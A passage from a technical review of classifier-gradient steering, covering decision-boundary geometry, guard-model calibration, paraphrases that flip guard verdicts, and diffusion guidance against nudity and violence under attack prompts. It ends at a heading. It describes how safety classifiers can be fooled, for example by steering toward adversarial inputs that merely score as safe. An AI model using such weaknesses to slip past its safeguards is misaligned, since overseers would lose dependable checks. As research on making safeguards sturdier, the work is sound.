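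The counterexample works because the classifier's slope is steep and keeps reversing over short distances. It doesn't depend on missing derivatives, since a sine wave can be differentiated any number of times. The simulated classifier does have a tiny jump at p = 0.7, where the ripple stops, but extending the ripple everywhere would remove the jump and increase the guidance error. A network of GELUs with large enough weights can approximate such a ripple as well as a network of ReLUs can.

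### Overfitting can produce the oscillation

The sine wave is artificial, but overfitting can have a similar effect. *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) studies classifiers that learn to tell real pictures from generated ones and whose gradients are then used to correct the diffusion model. If the generator is good, real and generated examples lie close together. A classifier that memorises its training set must then confidently give neighbouring points opposite labels, so its logit rises and falls steeply between them. The paper proves, in one dimension, that such a classifier's expected squared gradient error grows in proportion to the number of training examples.

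Harm classifiers may face the same conditions. Tran and colleagues used whole-response labels, so where a safe and a harmful response begin similarly, a classifier would have to separate nearly identical hidden states to memorise the labels.

To fix this, Verine and colleagues added a loss term that trains the classifier's gradient directly. The true gradient is unknown, but the noise added to each training picture is known, and fitting the gradient to a target computed from that noise gives the right answer on average. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones, fell from 1.94 to 1.91 on CIFAR-10, from 2.42 to 2.41 on one set of face pictures, and from 2.47 to 2.44 on another. These are very small improvements for a training step that took three to five times as long. Either the ordinary classifiers' gradients were already adequate,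 or the remaining errors did little damage to the pictures.

### Smooth and non-smooth classifiers on handwritten digits

Sahu and colleagues also compared two neural classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Both had the same layers and were trained on 60,000 noisy digits for 500 passes through the data. One used GELU and tanh units, which are smooth, and the other used ReLU and Hardtanh units, which have kinks. The smooth classifier had an accuracy of 0.867 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.4013, and the other had an accuracy of 0.861 and a loss of 0.4018. The team then used each one to guide a diffusion model, and used a third classifier, trained separately on clean digits, to check whether the generated pictures showed the requested digit. They did so more often when the smooth classifier guided the model. The smooth classifier also had shorter gradients on average and smaller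 second derivatives.

The close match in loss strengthens this comparison, because label entropy is the same for both classifiers and the small difference in loss must come from label divergence. But the losses are averages, and the classifiers could still differ at particular noise levels. Guidance strength is harder to rule out. The same scale factor gives a stronger push when the gradients are longer, so the ReLU classifier may have failed because the push was too strong. Testing each classifier over a range of scale factors would separate the effect of guidance strength from errors in gradient direction. The team also reports only one network of each type, so chance differences between training runs could have contributed.

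The experiment also did not measure guidance error, because the true label probabilities of noisy digits are unknown. The second derivatives are an imperfect guide to smoothness, because automatic differentiation calculates them at individual points and misses the abrupt changes of slope at kinks, which distinguish the two networks.

Ma and colleagues instead changed the smoothness of a single ready-made ImageNet classifier by replacing its ReLUs with softplus units, without retraining it. The FID of the guided pictures improved from 7.17 to 6.61, and the smoothest version tested did best. But the replacement also reduced the classifier's average calibration error from 0.34 to 0.07, so better calibration could explain some or all of the improvement.

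## Measurements of how close and steep classifier boundaries are

Sahu and colleagues designed their rippled classifier to have bad gradients, but ordinary trained classifiers may have much better ones. Most measurements of ordinary classifiers use images, because pixel values give an obvious way to measure how much an image has changed. For text, researchers have mostly compared how a classifier labels similar sentences, which is weaker evidence about gradients.

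### Estimating the distance to the boundary

For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b with its boundary at zero, the distance from x to the boundary is

|f(x)|/‖w‖

because the shortest route runs along w, and the score changes by ‖w‖ per unit of distance on that route. The move that takes x exactly to the boundary is −f(x)w/‖w‖².

A nonlinear score has different gradients at different points, so applying this formula once gives only an estimate. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies it repeatedly. It makes the estimated move, recalculates the score and gradient at the new point, and continues until the label changes. The steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool lengthens the total move by 2%.

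For f(x) = x² − 1, starting at x = 3, the boundary at x = 1 is 2 away, but the first estimate is 8/6, or 1.33. The next two steps add 0.53 and 0.13, for a total of 1.99, and the extra 2% then takes the state across the boundary. With many coordinates, the path may end at a boundary point that isn't the nearest one, so the result is an upper limit on the true distance.

### Measured distances for image classifiers

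Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues treated each image as a vector of pixel values and expressed each distance as a percentage of that vector's length. The average move that changed the label was 11% and 20% for two networks on handwritten digits, and 2.3% and 3.0% for two on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For two networks on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, it was 0.19% and 0.27%. These networks are now very old, and the two ImageNet classifiers got 31% and 43% of ordinary test images wrong.

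Better classifiers have close boundaries too. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one that had undergone adversarial training, which adds correctly labeled images that have been altered to cause mistakes to the training set. The table shows accuracy after a change of a given length in the most damaging direction the team could find. The distances come from 100 test images.

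| Length of change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65% |
| 1 | 0% | 36% |

Each picture has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.1, spread evenly, would alter each value by less than half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

The boundary is close to most images in several directions. For each image, the team found 50 directions that led to the boundary, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones and chosen to reach it in the shortest distance. Even along the tenth, a change of 0.25 cut the ordinary network's accuracy to about 10%.

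*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that random changes to ordinary images rarely alter the predicted class. This can be true even when the boundary is close because, as with noise added to a hidden state, very little of a random move points towards the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, a random move would need to be roughly 55 times as long as the shortest move to reach a flat boundary. A test with random noise can therefore make a classifier look much more stable than it is under gradient steering.

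### Curvature and thickness

A gradient step treats the boundary as flat, so its accuracy depends partly on how much the boundary curves. Let F be the difference between two classes' logits and H the matrix of its second derivatives. At a boundary point, the curvature along a unit vector v that lies in the boundary is

κ = vᵀHv/‖∇F‖

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured how decision boundaries curve near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Different images shared many of the curved directions. Together, 200 of these shared directions accounted for 60% to 64% of the length of a typical label-changing perturbation, compared with 25% for random noise. The directions in which labels change most easily therefore overlap with those in which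 boundaries tend to curve.

The same paper tested whether a mixture of images with the same label keeps that label. On ImageNet, mixtures of two images kept it about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually didn't. The set of images that a classifier gives the same label is therefore not convex. If harm classifiers are similar, a steering method can't rely on the safe set being convex, which would guarantee that projection onto it is continuous.

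Curvature is awkward to define for ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks with a smooth unit, the ELU. They also derived a new curvature formula, because the formulas in earlier papers disagreed, and checked it on simple shapes. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, and the training method affected curvature far more than the network's architecture or accuracy did. But these measurements can't be used to determine how sharply the gradient turns at the kinks of a ReLU classifier.

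Distance and curvature don't measure how steep the probability p is at the boundary. Multiplying a classifier's logit by ten leaves the boundary in place but makes p ten times as steep there. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a measure that reflects this steepness. They draw a line from an image to an altered version with a different label, then measure the length of the part where the difference between the two class probabilities falls within a chosen range. The average of this length over many images is the boundary thickness.

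For a two-class linear classifier and a range from 0 to 0.75, the thickness is ln(7)/‖w‖, or about 1.95/‖w‖. The earlier example, p = σ(50x), has a thickness of 0.039. A much longer step from the boundary crosses the whole steep region at once.

On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found the thinnest boundaries in networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Standard weight decay gave thicker boundaries, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, gave the thickest. Accuracy on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, rose in the same order. This supports a link between thickness and robustness, but the three training methods also change the classifier in other ways, so thickness may not be the cause. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses the volume of a thin layer around the boundary to estimate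 how much boundary there is, as a sign of the classifier's complexity.

### A lower score with the same content

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a classifier gets wrong, although a person would see no relevant difference. Steering can produce one by accident, because looking for the smallest change that brings the harm score below the threshold is the same problem as searching for an adversarial example. For a state at rest and α = 1, the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition is the same as the first step of DeepFool, an algorithm for finding adversarial examples.

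Steering an image with the gradient of an ordinary classifier would likely produce a picture that looks the same but now scores as safe. Adversarial training makes this harder, because the boundary is farther away and the shortest change that reaches it tends to alter the content more. In one example from Paiton and colleagues, the changes that made the adversarially trained network label a ship as a car included wheel-like shapes.

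The effects of changing a hidden state are harder to predict because the language model's later layers process the altered state. A small change might alter the answer completely or leave it as it was. The harm score at the steered layer can't show which happened, so someone has to assess the resulting text by other means.

A classifier can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even when its gradient is useless for steering. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences against adversarial examples. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, wrong, random, or too large or small to use. The team defeated six of these completely and one partially. The example p = σ(50x) shows why such defences are weak, because the slope at x = 0.2 is almost zero but the boundary is only 0.2 away.

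It can also be hard to tell whether a defence obfuscates its gradients. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs and cautioned that these might not cover every case. Other researchers then began to treat the list as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it isn't. For steering, an uninformative gradient is only a disadvantage, because it gives the designer no direction to follow and no dependable protection.

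### Guard-model scores near 0 and 1

I know of no comparable measurements of distance or thickness for text guard models, but several papers show how their scores are distributed. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 datasets. Average calibration error ranged from 14.4 to 28.5 percentage points for prompts and from 11.4 to 28.0 for responses. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

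A guard's design affects how smooth its score is. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict with one that computes a score in a single pass. The single-pass guard measures the similarity between its internal representation of the conversation and a few learned reference vectors for safe and harmful content, then combines the similarities using a form of log-sum-exp. Na says this keeps the score smooth and lets it take intermediate values. The design also limits the logit to between −10 and 10, so p never rounds to exactly 1 in single-precision arithmetic.

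One drawback of using the reasoning guard for steering is that its score depends on randomly sampled words as well as on the input, and a different word can change the score abruptly. When Na had the guard write new reasoning for the same inputs, 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of its verdicts on images changed.

*Safety Reconstructed* proposes another design, LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and compares how well a language model restores them when told the text is safe and when told it is unsafe. Its calibration error was 8.75 percentage points, compared with 13.84 for Qwen3Guard, a conventional guard. The score is an average over random choices of which parts to hide, so it would need enough samples to give a steady gradient.

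When a score is near 0 or 1, p has a small gradient, as with the sigmoid in the first section, but the logit's gradient may still be large. Calibration doesn't directly measure either gradient. For example, a guard that gave every text the same score, equal to the overall share of harmful texts, would be perfectly calibrated and have zero gradient everywhere.

### Paraphrases that change the verdict

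Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how often a guard model's verdict changes when a response is reworded. They had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, respond to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and paraphrase its responses. The same model then judged which paraphrases kept the original meaning.

The guards' scores run from 0 for unsafe to 1 for safe, with a threshold of 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original responses into three bins: unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) and safe (0.75 or more). The table gives the share of originals in each bin for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict.

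| Guard model | Safe bin | Ambiguous bin | Unsafe bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard v3 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| LLaMA Guard v3 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |

The high rates in the unsafe column may come from very few responses. The paper doesn't give bin sizes, but a rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500 responses in the safe bin, while 83.33% and 35.71% could come from just 5 of 6 and 5 of 14 responses.

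Two features of the method also raise the unsafe rates. A set counts if even one paraphrase changes the verdict, so if each of ten paraphrases independently had a 7% chance of changing it, about half the sets would count. And if most responses are safe and the scores are noisy, some safe responses will fall in the unsafe bin by chance, and their paraphrases will tend to score as safe.

Some of the paraphrases may not mean the same as the original. Pinneri and Louizos tested the judging model on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted were ones people had rated as close matches. With a much stricter confidence threshold, this rose to 92%, but the model missed over 93% of the true matches. The model was probably more precise in the main experiment, where the candidates were deliberate paraphrases. Still, in one of the paper's examples,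 a formal sentence about people returning to their "national jurisdictions" becomes "They should go back to their own country." The safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02, and many readers would find the second version more hostile.

A smaller test with sentences that people wrote and checked is more convincing. LLaMA Guard v3 8B gave the refusal "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average safety score of 0.96 across different prompts. But for at least one prompt, its score differed by 0.98 from the score of a more explicit refusal.

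*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) varies the wording of the prompt used to get a safety verdict from a model, which avoids the problem of equivalent meaning. Across 14 combinations of model and dataset, error rates were 13% to 40% on the tenth of items whose scores varied least and 44% to 53% on the tenth whose scores varied most. A score that changes with the prompt's wording is therefore a useful warning that the verdict may be wrong.

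These tests show that guards can be unstable between similar texts, but not that the score has a kink or a jump. If a continuous score differs by 0.98 between two paraphrases whose embeddings are a distance d apart, its slope must reach at least 0.98/d somewhere on the line between them. But paraphrases can use entirely different words, so d may be large and the slope gentle. Even a classifier with a linear logit, which has the same gradient everywhere, can give two paraphrases different verdicts. The tests also compare complete texts, so they don't measure the gradient of a classifier that reads a language model's hidden states.

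### Retraining and rescaling the score

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned each guard, without human labels, to give all the paraphrases in a set the same score. The target score depended on how the original scores were distributed. For example, if a few paraphrases scored much safer than the rest, the target was the 25th percentile, so that these outliers wouldn't raise it.

The average flip rate, with the three bins weighted equally, fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. The results are less favourable when the responses are split at the 0.5 threshold. Flip rates fell on the unsafe side for all six guards but rose on the safe side for five. For LLaMA Guard v3 8B, the unsafe-side rate fell from 59% to 50%, while the safe-side rate rose from 0.54% to 1.59%. Because far more responses were on the safe side, the total number of inconsistent sets may have grown.

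Accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate benchmark with human labels, improved by one to three percentage points for five guards and fell very slightly for the sixth. Calibration improved for the LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma models but worsened for both Granite Guardian models, which were the best calibrated to begin with.

The paper also tested temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T without retraining the guard. With T = 5, LLaMA Guard v3 8B's calibration error fell from 25.6 to 17.4 percentage points. No verdict changes at a threshold of 0.5, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change a logit's sign. Even so, ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate in the ambiguous bin fell from 50% to about 3%, because many confident scores moved into that bin. Dividing by 5 also makes p one-fifth as steep at the boundary and leaves its gradient's direction unchanged everywhere.

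## Experiments with classifier-guided image generation

Image generators are a useful test of gradient steering because they work on continuous numbers, so a small step along a gradient is at least possible. People can also see whether an image that scores well shows the right thing. The main limitation is that most classifiers in these experiments recognise birds, sports balls or facial attributes rather than harm. The experiments also usually steer the generator towards a class, whereas a safety method mainly has to steer it away from one.

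### An ordinary classifier on noisy pictures

In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small network to recognise faces labelled "female" in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. One copy saw only clean pictures. The other also saw pictures with the noise that a diffusion model adds, which builds up over 400 steps. The accuracy of the copy trained only on clean pictures fell to chance before step 100, long before the noise hides the face. Under the team's noise schedule, a picture at step 100 still has about 88% of its original amplitude.

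The team then measured how much the classifier's logits f and their gradients change from one noise level to the next. The noisy pictures x_t and x_{t−1} contain the same face and the same noise pattern in slightly different proportions:

S_l = ‖f(x_t) − f(x_{t−1})‖ / ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖

S_g = ‖∇f(x_t) − ∇f(x_{t−1})‖ / ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖

S_l measures steepness and cannot exceed the classifier's Lipschitz constant. S_g measures how fast the gradient changes, including any jump in the gradient at a kink. Both were much higher for the ordinary classifier. S_g is harder to interpret, because multiplying every logit by ten makes S_g ten times as large without changing the gradient's direction.

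When Vaeth and colleagues guided a diffusion model with the ordinary classifier's raw gradients, the updates were so large that the diffusion process could not recover and produced no images.

### Denoising first

A diffusion model can estimate the finished picture from a noisy one in a single step:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

Here ε(x_t) is the noise the model predicts, and √ᾱ_t is the share of the original picture's amplitude remaining. Classifying x̂₀ instead of x_t restored most of the ordinary classifier's accuracy and greatly reduced S_g, though not to the level of the noise-trained copy. It also used much more memory, because the gradient must pass back through the diffusion model as well as the classifier.

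That backward pass may itself improve the gradient. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, show that an ideal denoiser multiplies the classifier's gradient by

Cov[x₀|x_t] / ((1 − ᾱ_t)√ᾱ_t)

The covariance describes how the finished pictures that could have led to x_t differ. If they vary a lot in the colour of an object but hardly at all in some fine pixel pattern, the denoiser passes on the part of the gradient that changes the colour and suppresses the part that changes the pattern. If the variances are 1 and 0.0001, for example, equal gradients in the two directions produce pushes that differ by a factor of 10,000. Many adversarial examples rely on such fine patterns, so this filter should remove some of the worst directions.

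Denoising first introduces its own error, because x̂₀ is an average of possible pictures, and the score of an average can differ from the average score. Na and colleagues bound the difference by Lm, where L is the score's Lipschitz constant and m is the average distance of the possible pictures from their mean. The error can be larger when the score is steep. Suppose a one-dimensional picture will end at x = 0.2 with probability 0.25 and at x = −0.2 otherwise, and the harm score is σ(50x), where σ is the sigmoid. The average score is 0.25, but the mean picture is at −0.1, where the score is 0.007, so a system that steers only when the score exceeds 0.1 would do nothing. With the gentler score σ(5x), both values round to 0.38. The error shrinks towards the end of the process, when fewer finished pictures are still possible.

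### Averaging gradients over time

Vaeth and colleagues also replaced each gradient g with a running average:

v_t = βv_{t−1} + (1 − β)g

With β = 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 steps. If the errors at different steps are independent, averaging shrinks them to about 7% of their original size while keeping any direction the gradients share. It can't remove an error that points the same way at every step, such as a push toward some meaningless pattern.

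For much of the process, the ordinary classifier's averaged gradients had an S_g as low as the noise-trained classifier's. This is weak evidence that averaging made the gradients more accurate, because neighbouring averages differ by only 0.01(g − v_{t−1}). Averaging would therefore lower S_g more than 100-fold even if the gradients were pure noise.

Averaging also weakens the guidance in the early steps, because the average starts from zero. The team left out the usual correction for this because they did not trust gradients from the noisiest images. The weights on past gradients add up to 0.10 after 10 steps and 0.63 after 100. Some of the benefit could come from this weak early steering rather than from averaging. A test that increased the guidance strength on the same schedule, but without averaging, would separate the two effects.

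The sampling results are more convincing than the stability measure. On CelebA, denoising alone was enough to make guidance work, and adding the average with β = 0.99 gave the best match to real pictures of the target class. The FID from those pictures (class FID) was 13.9, better than the noise-trained classifier achieved at any guidance strength tested. On SportBalls, a synthetic dataset with baseballs as the target, the same combination raised the share of pictures classified as baseballs from 29.6% to 91.1% and lowered the class FID from 155.2 to 18.5. On CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face pictures, more than 99% of the outputs had the target label, and the class FID fell by 7.5 points.

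The distance from the whole dataset rose in the last two tests, from 54.4 to 69.6 for SportBalls and by 5.1 points for CelebA-HQ, as expected when a generator makes only one class. The accuracy figures deserve less weight than the class FIDs because the guiding classifier was also used to measure accuracy, and it would have counted adversarial examples as successes. The best guidance scale ranged from 10 to 150 across the three datasets, so a designer would have to tune it again for each new task.

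The team also tried dividing the average by the recent size of the gradients, as the optimiser Adam does. This made S_g worse at high noise levels, and picture quality fell faster as guidance became stronger.

### Adversarially trained guidance classifiers

Training on noisy pictures teaches a classifier to handle random changes, but the changes made by guidance are targeted. Kawar, Ganz and Elad therefore added adversarial training in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*. They added noise of random strength to each ImageNet picture, then took up to seven gradient steps towards a wrong label, within a distance of 0.5, stopping as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Without early stopping, a full attack combined with heavy noise could have overwhelmed the classifier at the start of training.

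Each classifier guided the same diffusion model, at the guidance strength that worked best for that classifier. In the table, precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
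| Noise-trained classifier with adversarial training | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The lower recall in the last row comes from the stronger guidance. When both classifiers used the same scale factor, the adversarially trained one had equal or better precision and recall at every strength tested. The MNIST experiment did not compare the smooth and kinked classifiers across a range of guidance strengths in this way.

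FID is an imperfect measure here because a neural network computes it, and guidance might produce patterns that improve the score without improving the picture. Kawar and colleagues therefore showed people 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same starting noise. Among people who expressed a preference, the majority chose the adversarially trained classifier's picture in 61.5% of pairs and the other picture in 31.5%. Individual answers were more evenly split, with 40.4% for the adversarially trained classifier's picture, 32.4% for the other, and the rest for no difference.

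These gains may not all come from adversarial training. The team trained the adversarially trained classifier from scratch but took the ordinary one from Dhariwal and Nichol, so the training recipes differed in other ways. On CIFAR-10, where the team trained both classifiers with the same architecture, the best FIDs were 7.58 and 7.62, against 7.67 without guidance. The diffusion models in both experiments already received the class label, so the classifier only had to refine images that mostly belonged to the right class.

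The adversarially trained classifier's gradients outline features of the object, while the ordinary classifier's look more like noise. This is probably because adversarial training penalizes reliance on any pattern that a small change can reverse. The classifier has to use larger features, such as a bird's shape or colour, so raising the class probability means changing those features.

Kawar and colleagues also argue that adversarial training constrains the gradient, because any change in the gradient changes the attack and therefore the training loss. This isn't always true, because adding the same function to every logit, as Srinivas and Fleuret did, changes each logit's gradient but cancels in the loss, so the attack stays the same. A rapid ripple would change the attack, but might point it in the wrong direction and so lower the training loss instead of raising it.

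Shen and colleagues later compared the gradients without a diffusion model. They started from a random background and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps. The adversarially trained classifier produced the most vivid picture of the target bird. The noise-trained classifier also produced a recognisable picture, but the ordinary one did not.

### Are noise-trained classifiers safer to follow?

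Shen and colleagues take this result as evidence that guidance with an ordinary classifier is more exposed to adversarial gradients, which reduce the loss without producing the requested content. In one run with an indigo bird as the target, guidance failed even though the classifier's loss became low.

Their theoretical argument uses Gaussian smoothing. If a loss stays between −C and C, its average over noise of width σ has a Lipschitz constant of at most

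C√(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.8C/σ

even if the original loss has jumps. For the unit step with σ = 0.1, the limit is 8 and the steepest slope is about 4. The gradient of the average also changes at a limited rate, at most 2C/σ². (The paper prints 2C/σ, but the integral in its proof gives the square.) A smoother gradient should also let the sampler take fewer, longer steps for the same accuracy.

The proposition is correct for an exact average, but a noise-trained classifier only approximates one, and ordinary training doesn't check the approximation's gradient. The bound also becomes weak near the end of generation, when σ is small, and it leaves out the denoiser, which filters the ordinary classifier's gradient.

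The paper proposes two fixes. One of them, random augmentation, shifts, resizes, recolours or partly covers several copies of the predicted picture and averages the gradients. These changes involve far fewer dimensions than pixel noise, so ten copies may be enough. The copies added about 5% to the time per step, because the classifier is small compared with the diffusion model.

The other fix is the Polyak step size, which changes the image by −η‖ε‖g/‖g‖², where g is the gradient and ε is the predicted noise. The step grows as the gradient shrinks, so it can be very long in flat regions. The smallest barrier correction carries the same risk because it has the same form, with the shortfall in place of ‖ε‖.

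Shen and colleagues added both fixes to an earlier method, FreeDoM, and tested them on face pictures. FID fell from 46.1 to 41.3 with text guidance and from 52.2 to 41.3 with sketch guidance. The pictures also matched the sketches better, with the average distance falling from 34.2 to 30.4. In a test on ImageNet, they took the gradient from one version of CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a text, and scored the pictures with a larger version. The score rose from 25.9 to 27.7. Using a different scorer reduces the risk of rewarding adversarial pictures, though the two versions may share some weaknesses.

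These tests don't show how much each fix contributed, but an experiment with human motion isolates the effect of the adaptive step size. The guidance in that experiment came from a formula instead of a neural network, so the team left out random augmentation. The task was to walk to a target while avoiding an obstacle, with a penalty of 100σ(50d) for coming a distance d inside the obstacle's edge. Apart from the factor of 100, this penalty is as steep as the report's standard example, σ(50x). The adaptive step reduced the average penalty from 7.55 to 0.31 and the squared distance from the target from 1.64 to 0.43. A competing method that averages over ten noisy copies reduced the penalty almost as much, to 0.39, but the squared distance was still 1.30.

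### The remedies on one task

Ma and colleagues made the fairest comparison, testing several remedies on ImageNet with the same diffusion model, number of steps and number of images.

| Guiding classifier | FID |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, given the noisy picture | 8.61 |
| Noise-trained | 8.27 |
| Ordinary, given the denoised estimate | 7.17 |
| Ordinary for the first 200 steps, noise-trained for the last 50 | 6.94 |
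| Ordinary, denoised estimate, softplus in place of ReLU | 6.61 |
| Ordinary, with all the team's changes | 5.19 |

Denoising the image before classifying it helped more than smoothing the classifier's units, and it made the ordinary classifier better than the noise-trained one. Vaeth and colleagues found something similar with images of faces. Noise training may therefore be less important than its smoother gradients suggest, provided there is enough memory for denoising. Repeating the guidance at each noise level barely helped in Ma's tests. FID was 7.06 with two rounds and 7.14 with three, while computing time rose from 14.1 hours with one round to 16 with two and 18 with three.

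The remedies address different errors, so a designer can combine them. Denoising gives the classifier the kind of input it was trained on, averaging over time removes errors that vary from step to step, and smoother units reduce abrupt changes in the gradient. Only adversarial training directly reduces the classifier's reliance on small, meaningless patterns, but it requires a new classifier. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their fixes can't eliminate adversarial gradients without training.

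### Steering away from nudity and violence

Experiments with unsafe content usually start from prompts that an attack has optimised to get past a generator's safeguards. Nguyen and Patel (2025), in *CGCE*, steer before the generator has drawn anything. Their classifier reads the prompt's embedding and estimates the probability p that it asks for a forbidden concept such as nudity. If p exceeds 0.5, the method changes the embedding by

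−η(‖e‖/‖g‖)g

where e is the embedding and g is the gradient of p, weighted towards the words most related to the concept. It repeats this until p falls below 0.5 or it reaches a fixed number of steps. Every move has length η‖e‖, so a small gradient doesn't slow the method down, unless p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

The classifier recognised over 99% of more than 3,000 adversarial prompts. It also flagged 7.2% of 30,000 ordinary captions with one text encoder and 11.3% with another. The method leaves unflagged prompts unchanged, but at these rates it would alter the embeddings of about 2,200 harmless captions with the first encoder and 3,400 with the second.

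Na and colleagues steer image generation with the gradient of a safety score for the predicted finished picture. On ordinary captions, the older generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an FID of 23.2 without guidance. Applying the gradient to the picture worsened this to 26.9, while applying it to the text embedding improved it to 22.0. However, guiding the text embedding slightly reduced the match between picture and caption, lowering the CLIP score from 32.0 to 31.1.

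On attack prompts meant to produce nudity, text guidance raised the share of safe pictures from 8% to between 79% and 92%, depending on the settings. These figures come from NudeNet, the same detector that supplied the gradient. When the team repeated the evaluation with another detector, text guidance still did better than the alternatives at a similar level of change to the picture, though the two detectors sometimes gave different results.

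The violence experiment is stronger evidence because the judge was a different kind of model from the one that supplied the gradient. The gradient came from CLIP's similarity between the picture and the words "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror", and GPT-4o decided whether each picture might be offensive or distressing. The table shows results for four generators at the strongest setting tested. The FIDs come from 1,000 ordinary captions.

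| Generator | Judged safe, unguided | Judged safe, guided | FID, unguided | FID, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 11% | 70% | 56.6 | 57.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 12% | 68% | 53.7 | 54.9 |
| SDXL | 4% | 77% | 49.0 | 49.4 |
| LCM | 2% | 80% | 60.9 | 62.3 |

Guidance evidently did more than improve the images' safety scores under CLIP, and it reduced quality only slightly on ordinary captions. But GPT-4o still classified 20% to 32% of the images from attack prompts as unsafe. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the backward pass through the diffusion model raised memory use from 8 to 45 gigabytes, or to 23 in half precision.

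Kil and colleagues avoid that backward pass by training their classifier on noisy pictures. It recognises four classes: scenes without people, clothed people, nude people, and clothed people with the lurid colour blotches that excessive guidance produces. The last class is a neat way to handle this side effect of guidance. Because the four probabilities add up to 1, raising the probability of "clothed person" also pushes the picture away from "clothed person with blotches".

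The method uses the same classifier to determine when to steer and which parts of the picture to change most. It reduced the share of pictures that Qwen3-VL rated as showing full nudity from 74.7% to 8.9% on the attack benchmark Ring-A-Bell and from 76.8% to 40.7% on another, MMA-Diffusion. Many of the remaining pictures showed partial nudity, and the share rated fully safe on MMA-Diffusion rose only from 8.2% to 16.2%. SAFREE, which removes unsafe directions from the prompt's embedding without using a classifier's gradient, raised the fully safe share to 54.8%.

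SAFREE also outperformed gradient guidance when measured with NudeNet. On MMA-Diffusion, NudeNet flagged 94.5% of the original pictures, 87.9% after gradient guidance and 34.8% after SAFREE. Adding gradient guidance to SAFREE reduced the flagged share to 24.9%, but it also moved the pictures for ordinary captions further from the original generator's, raising FID from 9.0 to 12.3.

Steering less often did not make the method less effective. The table gives the share of pictures that Qwen3-VL rated safe or partially nude.

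| Where and when the method steers | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, every step | 64.6% | 53.1% |
| Whole picture, only above the threshold | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Mainly the harmful region, every step | 74.7% | 55.5% |
| Mainly the harmful region, only above the threshold | 83.5% | 59.0% |

The abrupt switch at the threshold caused no visible loss here, but the Ring-A-Bell percentages are based on only 79 pictures, so the first two rows differ by two pictures. The regional versions also multiply the gradient by separate strength factors inside and outside the harmful region, and stronger guidance may explain part of their advantage.

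According to *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), a single unsafe condition may be a poor guide to what to avoid, how to change the image and when to stop if harmful and harmless features are mixed in the unfinished image. The paper's method instead bases the correction on the current state of the image, and it improved both image-based and text-based safeguards on standard benchmarks.

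## Experiments that steer language models through hidden-state classifiers

People can't inspect a steered hidden state by eye as they can a picture, so in most of these experiments researchers evaluate the text that the language model then generates.

### K-Steering: a few shrinking steps

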